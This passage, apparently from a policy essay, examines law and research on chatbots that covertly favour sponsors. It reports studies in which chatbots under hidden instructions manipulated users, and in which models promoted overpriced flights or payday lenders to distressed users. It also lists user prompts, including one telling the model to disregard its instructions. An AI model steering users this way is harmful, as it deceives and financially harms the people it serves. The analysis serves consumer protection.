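In an early post about generative AI, FTC staff distinguished malicious misuse from their main concern, which was firms steering people into harmful decisions, "deliberately or not". They wrote that manipulation can be unlawful when it leads people to act against their own goals, even if it does not harm every customer. They also said that a chatbot's output should clearly separate paid from unpaid content, and that people should know when a commercial relationship is behind a recommendation. This is staff guidance, so a court would not have to follow it.

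The FTC is using its consumer protection powers to investigate AI developers. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The reported requests concern safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so the investigation may reveal little about how the agency would treat a chatbot that favours sponsors.

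### One unlabelled recommendation under each law

Suppose a shop's AI assistant recommends €90 headphones to a customer because the manufacturer has paid, and doesn't label the recommendation as paid. An honest assistant would have recommended a €60 pair that suited her equally well, so she loses €30. The table gives the likely result under each test, though no court has decided such a case.

| Test | What the authority would have to show | Likely result |
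|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | A deceptive technique, an impaired decision and significant harm | Fails, because €30 is too little |
| Current EU consumer law | A misleading omission that affects a purchase | Unlawful |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | An interface likely to deceive or manipulate | Unlawful, if the assistant's answers count as part of the interface |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 12 | Profiling of a known minor, or profiling with sensitive data | Does not apply to an ordinary adult customer |
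| US law on deception | A misleading practice that matters to the buyer's choice | Unlawful |
| US law on unfairness | Substantial, unavoidable injury that benefits do not outweigh | Depends on how many buyers lost money |

Defenders of existing law are therefore largely right about hidden sponsorship. But the sponsorship is hard to prove, because the answer looks like ordinary advice. An authority would need the shop's contract with the manufacturer, its system prompt or its training records.

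If the shop adds a "Sponsored" label, most of these claims become much weaker. Yet in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, readers who saw such labels still chose sponsored books more than half the time. An assistant could label the €90 pair correctly and then attach warnings only to competing pairs. The best remaining argument would be that this selective treatment is misleading or manipulative. A court would have to decide whether it is, although philosophers still dispute what counts as manipulation.

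### Warnings that expose a chatbot's tactics

A more detailed warning may protect people better than a label. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. They analysed responses from 488 people in the United States, who had each chosen a question on which they had weak views. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions if they asked about managing money.

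After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. They then saw tags on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the chatbot promoted it. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. People who saw the warnings also rated the advice as more biased and were less willing to act on it.

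However, the chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the interface received that plan instead of detecting the manipulation itself. When Smith and colleagues used a separate language model to identify the tactics from the text, it agreed with human readers hardly more often than chance. The two human readers agreed with each other only moderately. A commercial version would therefore need either a much better detector or an operator willing to report its own manipulation.

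Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results do not show whether similar warnings would also turn people against honest advice. The participants discussed beliefs and bought nothing, and people may find it easier to resist a harmful aim, once exposed, than a slightly overpriced product. Participants also received the warnings and explanations together, so it is unclear which produced the effect. Still, the effect was large enough to suggest that disclosure could do far more than the usual one-word label.

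### Asking for a comparison table

Users can also protect themselves by changing what they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' earlier study of sponsored answers, using ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. Each model acted as a booking assistant whose system prompt favoured certain airlines, and had to choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700 on a comparable schedule. The researchers then added a short request to the user's message.

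| Request added to the user's message | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

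Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to ask for a table would be a cheap and powerful remedy. But the most successful request also told the model to choose by price, which is largely enough to decide between two similar flights. Such a request would help the woman with glasses less, because she needs to know which headphones fit, and a table can leave that out. Users must also suspect a problem before they think of asking, and most readers in the bookshop experiment didn't notice one. An operator that lost money to such requests could strengthen its instructions to the model or leave cheaper products out of the list.

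The requests would probably help people in trouble least. In another test, the user described financial distress and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer small, expensive loans. The two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials, and the open models in 958 of 1,000. The researchers did not try their requests in this test. They argue that someone in urgent need of money is in no position to compare offers, so developers would have to train models to refuse such promotions. Such training would filter what operators ask for, whereas the usual safeguards against misuse check users.

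### Duties of loyalty

Users would have less need to defend themselves if operators owed them loyalty. In 2016, the American law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that collect people's data as "information fiduciaries". The law requires a fiduciary, such as a lawyer, to act in another person's interest because that person has to trust them. Balkin wanted online companies to have a weaker duty than lawyers or doctors. The companies could still earn money from advertising, but they could not win people's trust and then use their data against them.

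Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen criticised this idea in 2019. They argued that a company that depends on targeted advertising has a fundamental conflict of interest with its users, so it cannot be loyal to them as a doctor is to a patient. They also pointed out that directors of American companies already owe duties to shareholders, and feared that a vague promise of loyalty would distract legislators from limiting the business model or breaking up dominant firms. Balkin replied that a legal duty to users would restrict what directors could do for shareholders, as other laws already do.

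Whether the duty changed anything would depend on how strict it was. A strict duty would require the booking site to recommend the €40 policy when the cover is identical, but a weak one might let it recommend the €60 policy as long as it disclosed the commission, which would add little to existing law.

A company would also have to make its system behave loyally, and instructing it to do so may not be enough. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials by default, and in 26% when instructed in its system prompt to serve only the customer. A loyal operator would do better to keep sponsors' names out of the model's instructions and commission out of its training goals, then check its answers.

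### Neutral assistants with a seal of approval

Ramge wants customers to have a wide choice of assistants that are as neutral as an independent price-comparison site. A seal of approval would identify them, and the government would shut down assistants that were fraudulent or unfairly manipulative. This addresses the cause of the problem more directly than a label does, because a neutral assistant would have no sponsor to favour.

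Somebody would have to pay for such an assistant, though. Many comparison sites live on commissions, which gives them the same conflict of interest as the booking site. If users paid instead, people who value a chatbot at less than it costs to run would keep using advertiser-funded ones. They may also be the people harmed most by bad advice. Public funding could help them, but only if they trusted a government that paid for their assistant.

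A seal would also need a reliable test. If an assistant misled only 2% of its users, an inspector would have to read about 150 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of including a misleading one, and she might not recognise it. With access to the system, she could change which products were sponsored, ask the same questions again and see whether the recommendations changed. The bookshop experiment similarly assigned sponsorship at random. She wouldn't have to define manipulation or prove what the operator intended. But this test would miss an assistant that flatters people to keep them talking, because no sponsor is involved.

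The inspector's income matters too, because an inspector whom operators could choose and pay would face the same pressure as the credit-rating agencies that overrated mortgage-backed securities. Ramge does not say who should award the seal, but he says the power to shut assistants down is safe only in a state governed by the rule of law that does not use AI to deceive its own citizens.
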